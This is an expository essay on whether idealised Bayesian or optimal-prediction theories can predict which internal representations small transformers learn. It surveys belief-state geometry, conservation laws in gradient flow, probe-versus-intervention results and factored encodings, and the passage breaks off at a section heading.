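# Can an idealised inference procedure predict which representation a trained transformer learns?

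## What is to be predicted, and by what

A transformer is a type of neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Almost all current language models are transformers. Their designers choose an architecture, a body of data and a training procedure, but not how the finished network works inside. That results from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, notes that although the training algorithm is fully explicit, knowing it does not fully explain which internal representations emerge.

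One way to predict which representation a transformer learns is to ask what an ideal learner would conclude from the same data. An idealised inference procedure, such as Bayesian inference, optimal prediction or the search for the shortest description of the data, ranks the possible solutions by how well they fit the data and by some measure of simplicity or optimality, without simulating training. Researchers can then examine the internals of a trained transformer to check whether the top-ranked solution is there. They have mostly done this with small transformers on synthetic tasks, where they know the ideal answer, and the findings may not apply to large language models.

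### The network and its training

Text reaches a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write one layer as two additions, leaving out some rescaling:

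h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as the layer receives it and h″ is what the layer passes on.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the values. It then multiplies the sum by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry (for example, replacing negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix. After the last layer,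 the network converts each vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

The next-token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, and 1/8 gives three bits. Gradient descent computes how the average loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. A single number, the seed, determines both the random initial weights and the random order of the data.

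Changing only the random seed can change the outcome. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the accuracies fell into two clusters, one high and one low. A theory that predicts a single outcome for such a task will be wrong about some of the runs.

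### Three kinds of tie

A network's function is its complete map from inputs to outputs. Its mechanism is the sequence of internal computations that turns inputs into outputs, and a circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable part of that computation. A representation is the way information is laid out in the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes. *Representation biases* (2025) calls something a representation when a researcher can reliably decode the information from the activations and those activations causally affect what the system does. Solutions can tie at each of these levels.

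Two solutions can agree on all the training data and disagree elsewhere. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers to turn statements into questions. A linear rule for this task moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while a hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the correct question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but the linear rule gives nonsense for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". In all the question examples used for training, the two rules gave the same answer, and all the networks, trained from 50 seeds, scored 100% on new sentences of that kind.

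Which rule the network learned depended on the statements in the training set that it only had to copy. When none of these statements had a clause between subject and verb, the network did not learn the hierarchical rule with any seed. When all of them did, it learned the rule with most seeds. With a mixture, some runs oscillated between the rules, and the runs that settled ended near 0% or near 100% on sentences that separate the rules, depending on the seed.

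Two solutions can also agree on every possible input and compute the answer differently. Nobody can check every input to a language model, so Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, used tiny networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour, which means a single picture shows the whole function. They took a network that draws a skull, produced by an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, and trained another by gradient descent to draw the same skull. Although the pictures matched, the evolved network's hidden neurons kept the regularities of the image largely separate, while the trained network's split them into redundant pieces that interfered with each other. Neither network was a transformer, and because the two came from different search methods, the comparison doesn't show how much networks trained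 by gradient descent differ from one another.

Small transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) vary in the mechanism they learn. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes one mechanism that multiplies its inputs and another that needs only absolute values, though *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats them as low-level variants of one abstract algorithm. Whether two mechanisms count as different therefore depends on the level of description. Even a single network may fit more than one description of its mechanism. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour and several algorithms can pass the usual causal tests, which makes a prediction about mechanism harder to confirm than one about outputs.

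Finally, two networks can carry out the same computation in different coordinates. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer doesn't change the output. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change it either, provided the neuron's nonlinear function scales with its input, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, uses the term functional symmetry for any change of weights that leaves the output the same on all inputs. Attention has a large family of these symmetries, because multiplying a head's query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensating in the key matrix leaves every attention score unchanged.

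Some of these changes affect measurements of activations. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed networks of two weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them, trained to place items in a hierarchy. They could choose weights that arranged the items' hidden activations in the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Requiring the smallest total squared weights rules this out, because the similarities between activations are then unique and the activations can vary only by a rotation or reflection. A preference for small weights therefore makes the geometry of the activations predictable, at least in these linear networks.

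In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained transformers. In theory, individual coordinates have no special meaning, and rotating the stream's activations preserves all distances and angles. They tentatively attributed the effect to Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. If they are right, a theory that considers only the data and the function cannot predict the effect, because it comes from the optimiser.

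### Bayes' rule, and two things it can be about

Bayes' rule compares two hypotheses A and B in the light of data D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the posterior odds. On the right, the first factor is the ratio of the probabilities the two hypotheses gave the data, and the second is the prior odds, the odds before any data. Suppose the prior odds are 3 to 1 for the linear rule over the hierarchical one. A million ambiguous sentences leave the odds at 3 to 1, because both rules predict those sentences equally well. One revealing sentence, to which the hierarchical rule gives probability 0.9 and the linear rule 0.01, changes the odds to 30 to 1 for the hierarchical rule. When solutions predict the data equally well, a Bayesian theory's prediction is its prior, so the prediction is only as well justified as that prior.

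Researchers call transformers "Bayesian" in two senses, which differ in what is unknown. In one, the unknown is a hidden variable behind the prompt, and the network updates its predictions as it reads, while its weights stay fixed. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) tested small transformers on a task where the hidden variable was a one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, new for each sequence and revealed one pair at a time. After four pairs, 16 outputs are left, so the ideal predictor gives each a probability of 1/16, an uncertainty of 4 bits. On pairings held out from training, the transformer's predictions for new inputs fell short of the ideal by less than a thousandth of a nat (a nat is about 1.44 bits). One reason to expect a close match is that, with unlimited data, the Bayesian predictor has the lowest next-token loss, whatever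 the architecture.

In the other sense, the unknown is the solution that training reaches. The hypotheses are strategies or weight settings, the data are the training set, and the claim is that training reaches solutions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability. Posterior odds of 3 to 1 for a linear solution over a hierarchical one would then predict about three linear runs for every hierarchical one. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly do not claim that training works this way. A transformer could update perfectly on its prompt even if the gradient descent that produced it did not resemble any Bayesian procedure, and the theorem about the lowest loss does not determine which of several equivalent mechanisms does the updating.

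A theory of either sort may predict behaviour, meaning the network's outputs on inputs that training did not cover. It may predict activation geometry, meaning which inputs the network places near each other and along which directions, usually up to a rotation. It may also predict the mechanism, or when in training any of these appears. Predicting one of these correctly is weak evidence that the theory is right about the others, as the two skulls show.

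### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the whole difficulty has one input x, one hidden value w₁x and one output w₂w₁x. The task is to multiply by six, so the loss is ½(6 − w₁w₂)². Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 6 has zero loss and computes the same function, but the hidden value differs between pairs because it depends on w₁.

Under a Gaussian prior in which the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the density falls as w₁² + w₂² grows. Since (w₁ − w₂)² cannot be negative, w₁² + w₂² is at least 2w₁w₂ = 12 on the curve w₁w₂ = 6. It equals 12 only where the weights are equal, at (2.45, 2.45) and (−2.45, −2.45). The pair (3.46, 1.73) has a sum of squares of 15 and a density about 4.5 times lower. Ranking solutions by flatness, meaning how slowly the loss rises as the weights move away, also puts the equal weights first, because the steepest curvature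 of the loss at a point on the curve is also w₁² + w₂². The general formula in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) likewise gives 12 when the weights are equal.

Now train the network. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and here it moves the weights at the speeds

dw₁/dt = (6 − w₁w₂)·w₂

dw₂/dt = (6 − w₁w₂)·w₁

Multiply the first line by 2w₁ and the second by 2w₂. The right-hand sides become identical, and the left-hand sides are the rates of change of w₁² and w₂². The two squares therefore always grow or shrink by the same amount, and w₁² − w₂² keeps its starting value for ever. This is a conservation law, and together with w₁w₂ = 6 it settles the end point. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, solve the pair of equations for positive weights. With c for the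 conserved difference and 6 as the target,

w₁² = (c + √(c² + 144)) / 2

| Start | c = w₁² − w₂² | End point |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | (2.45, 2.45) |
| (0.3, 0) | 0.09 | (2.46, 2.44) |
| (3, 0) | 9 | (3.46, 1.73) |

From (1, 1) the flow ends exactly where the prior is highest, and from a small start such as (0.3, 0) it ends close by. From (3, 0) it does not end near there, even though the data, loss and set of perfect solutions are the same. Testing only small starting weights would therefore make the Bayesian ranking seem to predict training better than it does.

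The starting weights also affect how fast the network learns. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that the rate of learning depends on the conserved difference as well as on the current product. The product w₁w₂ grows at the rate (6 − w₁w₂)(w₁² + w₂²), which is 10 at (1, 1) and 54 at (3, 0), so the unbalanced network learns much faster at first. From (1, −1), the flow never reaches w₁w₂ = 6, because the weights shrink together towards (0, 0), where the loss is 18 and the gradient is zero.

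Real training does not conserve the difference exactly. A single step of size η multiplies it by 1 − η²(6 − w₁w₂)², which shrinks it by 0.36% for η = 0.01 at (3, 0). Noise from random batches also disturbs it. Weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, removes it altogether, so every limit point is balanced regardless of the start in the networks covered by *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026).

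Conservation laws also leave more undetermined when there are more weights. If w₁ and w₂ become two-by-two matrices, Nguyen and Montúfar count four independent ways to change the weights without changing the function, but only three conserved quantities. The starting values of those three determine how strongly each matrix stretches its input, but they don't determine a remaining rotation or reflection, which one can find only by following the training path.

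Attention has conservation laws of the same form, which tie query weights to key weights and value weights to output weights. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked the supposedly conserved quantities in a six-layer transformer trained to imitate Shakespeare for 20,000 updates, using plain gradient descent on random batches and no weight decay. Many of these quantities drifted less than comparable ones not covered by any such law, most clearly for queries and keys. For the value and output weights in two of the six layers, the drift was smaller only during the first 5,000 updates.

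## Predicting activation geometry from the data source

One theory derives a representation from the process that generates the training sequences, without reference to weights or training. An ideal predictor must keep track of certain information while reading those sequences, and the theory predicts that this information will appear in the residual stream in a particular shape. The theory comes from computational mechanics, a framework for studying the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

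### Belief states

The theory treats the data source as a hidden Markov model, which has several states. At each step, the model emits a token and either changes state or stays in the same one, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. In state A it emits 0 and moves to B. In B it emits 1 and moves to C. In C it emits 0 or 1 with equal probability and moves back to A.

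The belief state is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given the tokens so far. Write it as a row vector η. For each token x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. When the observer sees x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the probability of x under the old belief.

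Suppose an observer knows how the source works but not which state it is in, and starts with the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) over (A, B, C). Then a 1 appears. State B always emits 1 and leads to C, so it contributes 1/3 to C. State C emits 1 half the time and leads to A, so it contributes 1/6 to A. State A cannot emit 1. Dividing these contributions by their sum, 1/2, gives the new belief (1/3, 0, 2/3). If the next token is another 1, only C can have emitted it, so the source must now be in A. If the next token is a 0 instead, the belief becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0).

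Different beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token. After the tokens 1, 0 the belief is (1/2, 1/2, 0), and after 0, 1 the source is certainly in C. In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that is certain to be 0 in the second case but has a 1/4 chance of being 0 in the first.

The belief state determines the probability of every possible continuation. A predictor that treats two pasts alike when their continuations have different probabilities will eventually give a wrong probability, which raises its average loss. This argument is strongest for a network whose only memory of the past is a running state. A transformer can access all earlier tokens at every position, so it could compute each next-token prediction from scratch without storing the difference between the pasts 1, 0 and 0, 1. Whether transformers store such differences is therefore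 an empirical question.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. The source above can produce only a few of these points, but some sources can produce infinitely many. One example is Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. Each state has a most likely token, which the source emits with probability α on entering that state, and the source moves to each of the other two states with probability x. Any state can emit any token, so no token rules a state out. The update for each token shrinks the triangle into a smaller, distorted triangle towards one corner. The latest token places the belief in one of three smaller triangles, the token before it places the belief in one of three still smaller triangles inside that one, and so on without end, which produces a fractal.

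### The first test in a transformer

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream on Mess3 sequences. For every possible input, they computed the ideal belief b and recorded the activation a. They then used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c for which Wa + c came closest to b. This gave a plane in the final residual stream on which the activations reproduced the predicted fractal.

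The shape emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not a product of the fitting.

They also tried a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ. There are 36 possible beliefs about its hidden state, and many of them give the same next-token probabilities. The regression failed on the final layer but worked on the activations of all layers combined. Distances between the represented beliefs followed the distances between the ideal beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 would be perfect) and the differences in next-token probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore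 kept distinctions between beliefs that it did not need to predict the next token. The final layer can lose these distinctions because it only has to produce next-token probabilities, but the theory doesn't predict which earlier layers will hold them.

In an earlier post of the same title, the team wrote that they had tested whether the beliefs and their geometry are present, but not whether the network updates its beliefs as the formula requires. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes stricter tests, in which a candidate set of internal states must also reproduce the transitions between states on held-out sequences. The tests include an untrained transformer for comparison.

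### Readable information and used information

A regression can find information that the network never uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested for this in the network that Shai and colleagues had trained. They shifted its activations within the plane found by regression, so that the regression would give a different belief. They then compared the network's output with the correct probabilities for that belief, and found that the shift had barely changed the output.

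They then tried two alternatives. One was ridge regression, which penalises large weights. In the other, they ignored reading accuracy and searched directly for the plane in which interventions had the right effect.

| How the plane was chosen | Error in reading the belief | Error after intervening | Angle to the directly fitted plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
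| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Direct fit to interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The plane that was best for reading the beliefs was almost perpendicular to the one that controlled the output. Emneby and colleagues trace this to the formula for regression weights. If one describes the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n)

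where n is the number of samples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Without the penalty, a direction with a variance and covariance of 0.00000001 gets the same weight as one with a variance and covariance of 5. The activations varied by about that tiny amount along the directions that ordinary regression favoured. A small penalty removes these directions from the fit and hardly affects the others.

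Sampling noise cannot explain the result, because the researchers used every sequence of up to eight tokens, weighted by its probability. The network contained a faint trace of the beliefs in directions that had almost no effect on its output, which optimal prediction allows but does not require.

The original claim holds in a corrected form, because one plane both carries the beliefs and controls the predictions. But Emneby and colleagues found the right penalty by checking which one made interventions work best. If they had looked only at how accurately the beliefs could be read, they would have chosen the wrong plane. They saw the same pattern for people's birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B, where intervening along the ordinary regression direction was no better than not intervening.

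Interventions have also worked in other networks. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on sequences from interacting agents, then replaced its representation of the belief about one agent with that of a different belief. The resulting predictions matched the ideal predictions for the new belief almost as closely as the unmodified network's predictions matched those for its original belief. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) intervened on Qwen3.5-9B, a language model given sequences from hidden Markov models in its prompt. Inserting a belief usually moved the model's predictions towards those the belief implies, while a control with random beliefs did not.

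### What attention can compute in parallel

The exact update is a chain in which each step starts from the result of the previous one. A single attention layer cannot work through such a chain. It computes a contribution from each earlier position separately and adds them up. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the best sum of this kind would look like, and proposed

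r = P(S) + Σₛ [P(S | zₛ) − P(S)]

Here S is the current hidden state, P(S) is its distribution before any tokens are seen, and zₛ is the token at position s. Each token contributes the same correction to P(S) as it would if it were the only token seen.

The constrained update is easy to compute for Mess3 because each later step multiplies a token's correction by 1 − 3x. For example, if x = 0.15, α = 0.6 and the tokens are 0 and then 1, the belief starts at one third for each state. The 0 on its own would give a belief of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), which is a correction of (+0.267, −0.133, −0.133). One step later, this correction is multiplied by 0.55 and becomes (+0.147, −0.073, −0.073). The 1 adds a correction of (−0.133, +0.267, −0.133). Adding both corrections to the starting belief gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), whereas the exact update gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The constrained update ranks the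 states correctly but gives the third too little probability.

The formula predicts that attention in a one-layer network should depend on the distance between tokens, not on which tokens they are, and should be multiplied by 1 − 3x with each additional step of distance. The vectors that attention moves between positions should point towards the three corners of the triangle. Between attention and the MLP, the activations should form a different fractal from the one for exact beliefs.

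Piotrowski and colleagues observed all of this in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3 with many settings. The intermediate fractal closely matched the formula for α between 0.2 and 0.6, and deviated increasingly from it outside that range. One possible reason is that the sum does not always stay within the triangle. With the settings that Shai and colleagues used (x = 0.05, α = 0.85), just two identical tokens in a row give one state a "probability" of 1.29. After attention, the MLP warped the intermediate fractal into the one for exact beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues could describe this warping only roughly, as stretching some regions and compressing others.

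Their most striking prediction is that the network needs more than one attention head when x is greater than 1/3. In this range, the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so the corrections should alternate in sign with distance. One head can't produce this alternation because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did have a distorted geometry and worse predictions in this range. Networks with two heads learned to send opposite vectors through them, and their geometry was again close to the ideal.

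One prediction failed. The token vectors at the first two positions lay along the predicted line but pointed the opposite way, and Piotrowski and colleagues say they do not know why. They also do not explain why gradient descent arrives at this solution. Their theory uses the architecture as well as the data source, but not the starting weights or the training path.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

Even if the MLP can repair most of attention's errors, the final predictions may still differ from the ideal. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much they differ using what they call Bayesian wind tunnels, which are tasks where researchers can compute the exact posterior at every position and there are far too many possible cases for a network to memorise. They calculated the gap in bits between the uncertainty of the network's prediction and that of the ideal one. In the task of pairing inputs with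 outputs, the average gap was between 0.003 and 0.007 bits for their transformers and 1.85 bits for an MLP of similar size that received the whole sequence at once.

In a harder task, every sequence came from a new hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence began with a description of its model, which the network had to read and then apply. Training sequences had 20 observations.

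| Network | Gap at 20 observations | Gap at 50 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000075 bits | 0.029 bits |
| MLP of the same size | 0.41 bits | 0.40 bits |

The transformer's error grew smoothly past the training length of 20 observations and was nearly the same for all five seeds. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the network learned an update it can apply at any position. Good predictions at the training length don't guarantee that a network has learned such an update. A version without attention in the top two layers had a gap of only 0.0016 bits at 20 observations, but its gap at 50 was 1.79 bits, much larger than the MLP's.

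Two details limit what the result shows about representations. The paper describes the training target in one place as the next observation and in another as the distribution over hidden states. If it was the distribution, the network was trained directly to produce the belief state, and finding it in the network would be unsurprising. The tiny gap also depends on the particular transformer, although the ideal answer was the same for all the networks. In a comparison of architectures, a transformer of similar size had a gap of 0.049 bits, about 650 times larger, while Mamba, a network that updates a running state and has no attention, had a gap of 0.024 bits.

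### How gradients shape attention

In the pairing task, Agarwal and colleagues found that attention patterns hardly changed late in training, between 100,000 and 150,000 steps, but the outputs of attention spread out along a curve, ordered by how uncertain the ideal prediction was. A position on the curve distinguishes certain predictions from uncertain ones but does not identify which outputs are still possible.

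A companion paper, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derives how training changes a single attention head. Let αᵢⱼ be the attention weight that position i gives to position j, and sᵢⱼ the score behind it. Let vⱼ be the value at position j, and uᵢ the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output at position i. The output should move in the direction opposite to uᵢ. For a step size η, the changes are

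Δsᵢⱼ = −η αᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ − average of uᵢ·v)

Δvⱼ = −η Σᵢ αᵢⱼ uᵢ

where the average uses the current attention weights. The first line raises the score of positions whose values reduce the loss more than average. The second moves each value in the direction that helps the positions attending to it, in proportion to how much they attend.

Suppose a position divides its attention equally between two others, with u·v equal to −1 for the first and +1 for the second, so the average is 0. With a step size of 0.1, the first score rises by 0.05 and the second falls by 0.05, which changes the attention from 50/50 to about 52.5/47.5. The first value now receives more of this position's gradient, so it becomes more useful to the position, and the position's attention to it increases further. This feedback loop makes values specialise. Once all the values a position attends to are equally useful, its scores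 stop changing, but the values can keep changing while any error remains. This fits the late stage of the pairing task.

The factor αᵢⱼ also means that a position with almost no attention gets almost no correction. Small differences in the starting weights could therefore grow, which a theory based only on the data source cannot account for. Agarwal and colleagues add that the updates average out to noise and no circuit forms when the encoding of the tokens changes from one training sequence to the next.

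The account does not fully explain belief geometry. The two equations hold for any task, so they explain why attention and values specialise together but not why the result should be a map of beliefs. They describe one head in one layer, without a residual stream, trained with small steps of plain gradient descent instead of Adam. Agarwal and colleagues compare the process to expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and updating the groups. They call this comparison an interpretation and do not prove that training optimises a matching objective.

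The main experiment is also weak support for the theory. A single head was trained to predict a sequence drawn from eight symbols, in which each symbol tends to repeat. Guessing all symbols with equal probability gives a loss of 2.079 nats, and the lowest possible loss is about 1.829. After 1,000 steps, ordinary gradient descent had reduced the loss to 2.058, only 8% of the way to the minimum. With a step size ten times larger for the values, the loss was 1.970. The larger step size sped up learning, but neither network came close to the ideal predictor whose geometry the theory is meant to explain.

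### A belief in two parts

A network that predicts almost perfectly may still not hold the belief state in one place. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 weights, on groups of three tokens in random order. One token shows the value of a common cause, plus or minus. The other two show its effects, each of which matches the cause with probability p. They used three sets of tokens, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

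Suppose p is 0.8 and the network has seen one effect, a plus. The odds that the cause is plus are 4 to 1. If the other effect is also plus, the odds rise to 16 to 1, and if it is minus they return to 1 to 1. The ideal belief before the cause appears can therefore take five values, for two pluses, one plus, no net evidence, one minus and two minuses.

The researchers found that the direction carrying the belief after attention took only three values. Attention in these networks roughly averages the tokens, and the average of two pluses is the same as one plus. The length of the residual vector encoded the number of effects seen, and was shorter after two tokens than after one. Just before the output, a standard step called LayerNorm divides the vector by a measure of its length. This measure is smaller after two tokens, so the division enlarges the belief, which accounts for most of the missing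 difference between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1. When Mohammadpour and Franke artificially shifted the belief after attention, the predictions for the cause and the remaining effect changed together, approximately as Bayes' rule requires.

Chedid makes the general point that attention can compute a Bayesian average exactly and still lose information that prediction needs. An analysis must therefore separate what the representation has lost from errors in how the final layer uses the representation. In these transformers, the average lost the count, but the rest of the residual vector kept it.

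The same study also tested cases where optimal prediction on the training data is compatible with any answer. For one set of tokens in each network, training never included predicting the cause after both effects. The networks generalised in the right direction, but their predictions were not confident enough because the vector shrank only 67% as much in these cases as it did for the other tokens.

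### What the data source leaves open

Optimal prediction determines which information a network needs but largely leaves open how the network stores it. Stretching or skewing the triangle of beliefs loses no information, because a later layer can reverse the change. The regression used by Shai and colleagues also reverses such changes, so a good fit does not show that distances in the raw activations match distances between beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues used a stricter method, principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance without using the beliefs. The fractal was still visible, in some cases after a slight rotation. But for x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, a third direction accounted for 21% of the variance in the final residual stream, although two directions are enough to represent the beliefs.

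The constrained update also does not always determine scale. It determines a value's contribution, which is the value's length multiplied by the attention it receives, but not the two factors separately. In the networks of Piotrowski and colleagues, the second position attended unusually strongly to the first, and the values at the first position were correspondingly short.

The geometry also does not identify the mechanism. In the hidden Markov task of Agarwal and colleagues, Mamba's final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, even though Mamba makes its predictions by updating a running state instead of attending to earlier positions. If a source has several independent parts, a network can make the same ideal predictions by tracking every combination of their states or by tracking each part separately.

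## Joint and factored encodings of the same beliefs

The simplest source that allows both a joint and a factored encoding of the same beliefs has two parts that run side by side. Each part has two states, P and Q. From P, a part always emits a 1 and moves to Q half the time. From Q, it either emits a 1 and stays or emits a 0 and moves to P, with equal probability. An observer sees one letter for each pair of digits: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) use a source of this kind in *Transformers learn factored representations* to compare the two encodings.

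A joint encoding stores a probability for each combination of states (PP, PQ, QP and QQ), while a factored encoding stores a separate belief about each part. Suppose each part is equally likely to be in either state when the letter B appears. The first part emitted a 0, so it must now be in P. The second emitted a 1, so it is now in P with probability 1/3. The factored encoding stores 1 and 1/3, and the joint encoding stores (1/3, 2/3, 0, 0).

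### Counting dimensions

A belief over d states varies in d − 1 dimensions, because the probabilities add up to one. If N parts have d₁, d₂, …, d_N states, the number of combinations is the product of these numbers, so the two encodings need

joint: d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

factored: (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

For the two-part source, the joint encoding has 3 dimensions and the factored encoding has 2. For five parts with three states each, the joint encoding has 242 and the factored encoding has 10. For ten such parts, the numbers are 59,048 and 20.

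The factored encoding loses nothing if the parts are conditionally independent, which means that they move independently once the observer knows the token. The update matrix for each token is then a tensor product, T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾, so the probability of any combined move is the product of the probabilities of the separate moves. If the belief before the token is also a product, η₁ ⊗ η₂, the update gives

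(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾) = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ η₂T₂⁽ˣ⁾

This is a product again, so a network can update its belief about each part without using its belief about the other. Multiplying the separate beliefs recovers the joint one, and adding joint probabilities recovers the separate ones (the first part is in P with probability PP + PQ). The condition still holds if one part's behaviour depends on what another has just emitted, because the token reveals what that was.

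A linear regression can recover each part's belief from either encoding, since computing it from the joint encoding takes only addition. A successful regression therefore doesn't distinguish the two encodings, but the number of directions in which the activations vary does. With five three-state parts, the product beliefs form a ten-dimensional surface that curves through all 242 dimensions of the joint encoding, whereas in the factored encoding the same beliefs lie in a flat ten-dimensional space.

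The output layer can also work directly from factored beliefs, without the network having to form the joint belief. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, one from each part, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per part. If earlier layers convert the beliefs into these terms, the final layer can add them, and the softmax turns the sum back into a product.

### Five hidden factors

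To find out which encoding training produces, Shai and colleagues built a source from five parts, called factors. Three were copies of Mess3, which has three symbols, and two were Bloch Walks, which have four. No finite hidden Markov model can reproduce a Bloch Walk, but, as with Mess3, the information needed to predict it varies in just two dimensions. Each combination of symbols became one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, and a start marker brought the vocabulary to 433. The token numbers did not indicate that there were five factors.

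The researchers trained the main network, which had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, on eight-token sequences using Adam without weight decay. They counted how many dimensions held 95% of the variance in its final-layer activations. By this measure, the joint encoding would need 135 dimensions and the factored one 10. The count was about 100 before training, fell below the 10 predicted for the factored encoding early on, and then settled at 11.

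This network could not have used the full joint encoding, which does not fit in a 120-dimensional stream. But a network with 480 dimensions, more than enough for it, also ended up close to the factored prediction. The result did not change meaningfully with longer sequences of 33 and 101 tokens, or when the factors were linked in a chain, where the symbol from one factor set the parameters of the next. The count for the chain fell to 10.

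The result was less sharp in older architectures. A simple recurrent network, which updates a running state instead of using attention, needed 10 dimensions with a 32-dimensional state and about 16 with a 64-dimensional state. LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what the state keeps, spread their activations over more dimensions even at size 32. The simple recurrent network was still much closer to the factored prediction when its state had 256 dimensions, enough for the joint encoding, so the preference is not unique to attention, though its strength depends on the architecture.

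The total number of directions can be low even if the factors do not each have their own subspace. Shai and colleagues therefore varied the symbols of one factor at a time, holding the other four fixed, and found the directions in which the activations moved. The counts for the five factors added up to 14, compared with 12 for the pooled data, so the subspaces shared few directions. Subspaces can share no directions without being orthogonal (for example, two lines at 45 degrees), though the paper treats this comparison as a test of orthogonality. Its second test is stricter because it uses the angles between subspaces to score their overlap from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (complete). During training this score dropped markedly for all ten pairs of factors, but only for each factor's two strongest directions, which were enough to show most of the predicted belief geometry.

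The separation of the factors begins in the token embeddings, before the first layer. After training, the embedding table had about 12 significant directions, the number needed to identify the symbols of the five factors (2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3). It had no such structure before training.

These experiments provide less evidence about memory than the earlier work on belief states. Each factor's next-symbol probabilities determine the whole belief about that factor, so a network that kept only the information needed to predict the next token would have the same geometry as one that kept full beliefs. The experiments test whether the network separates the factors, but not whether it would also separate information that only helps predict later tokens.

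### When factoring costs accuracy

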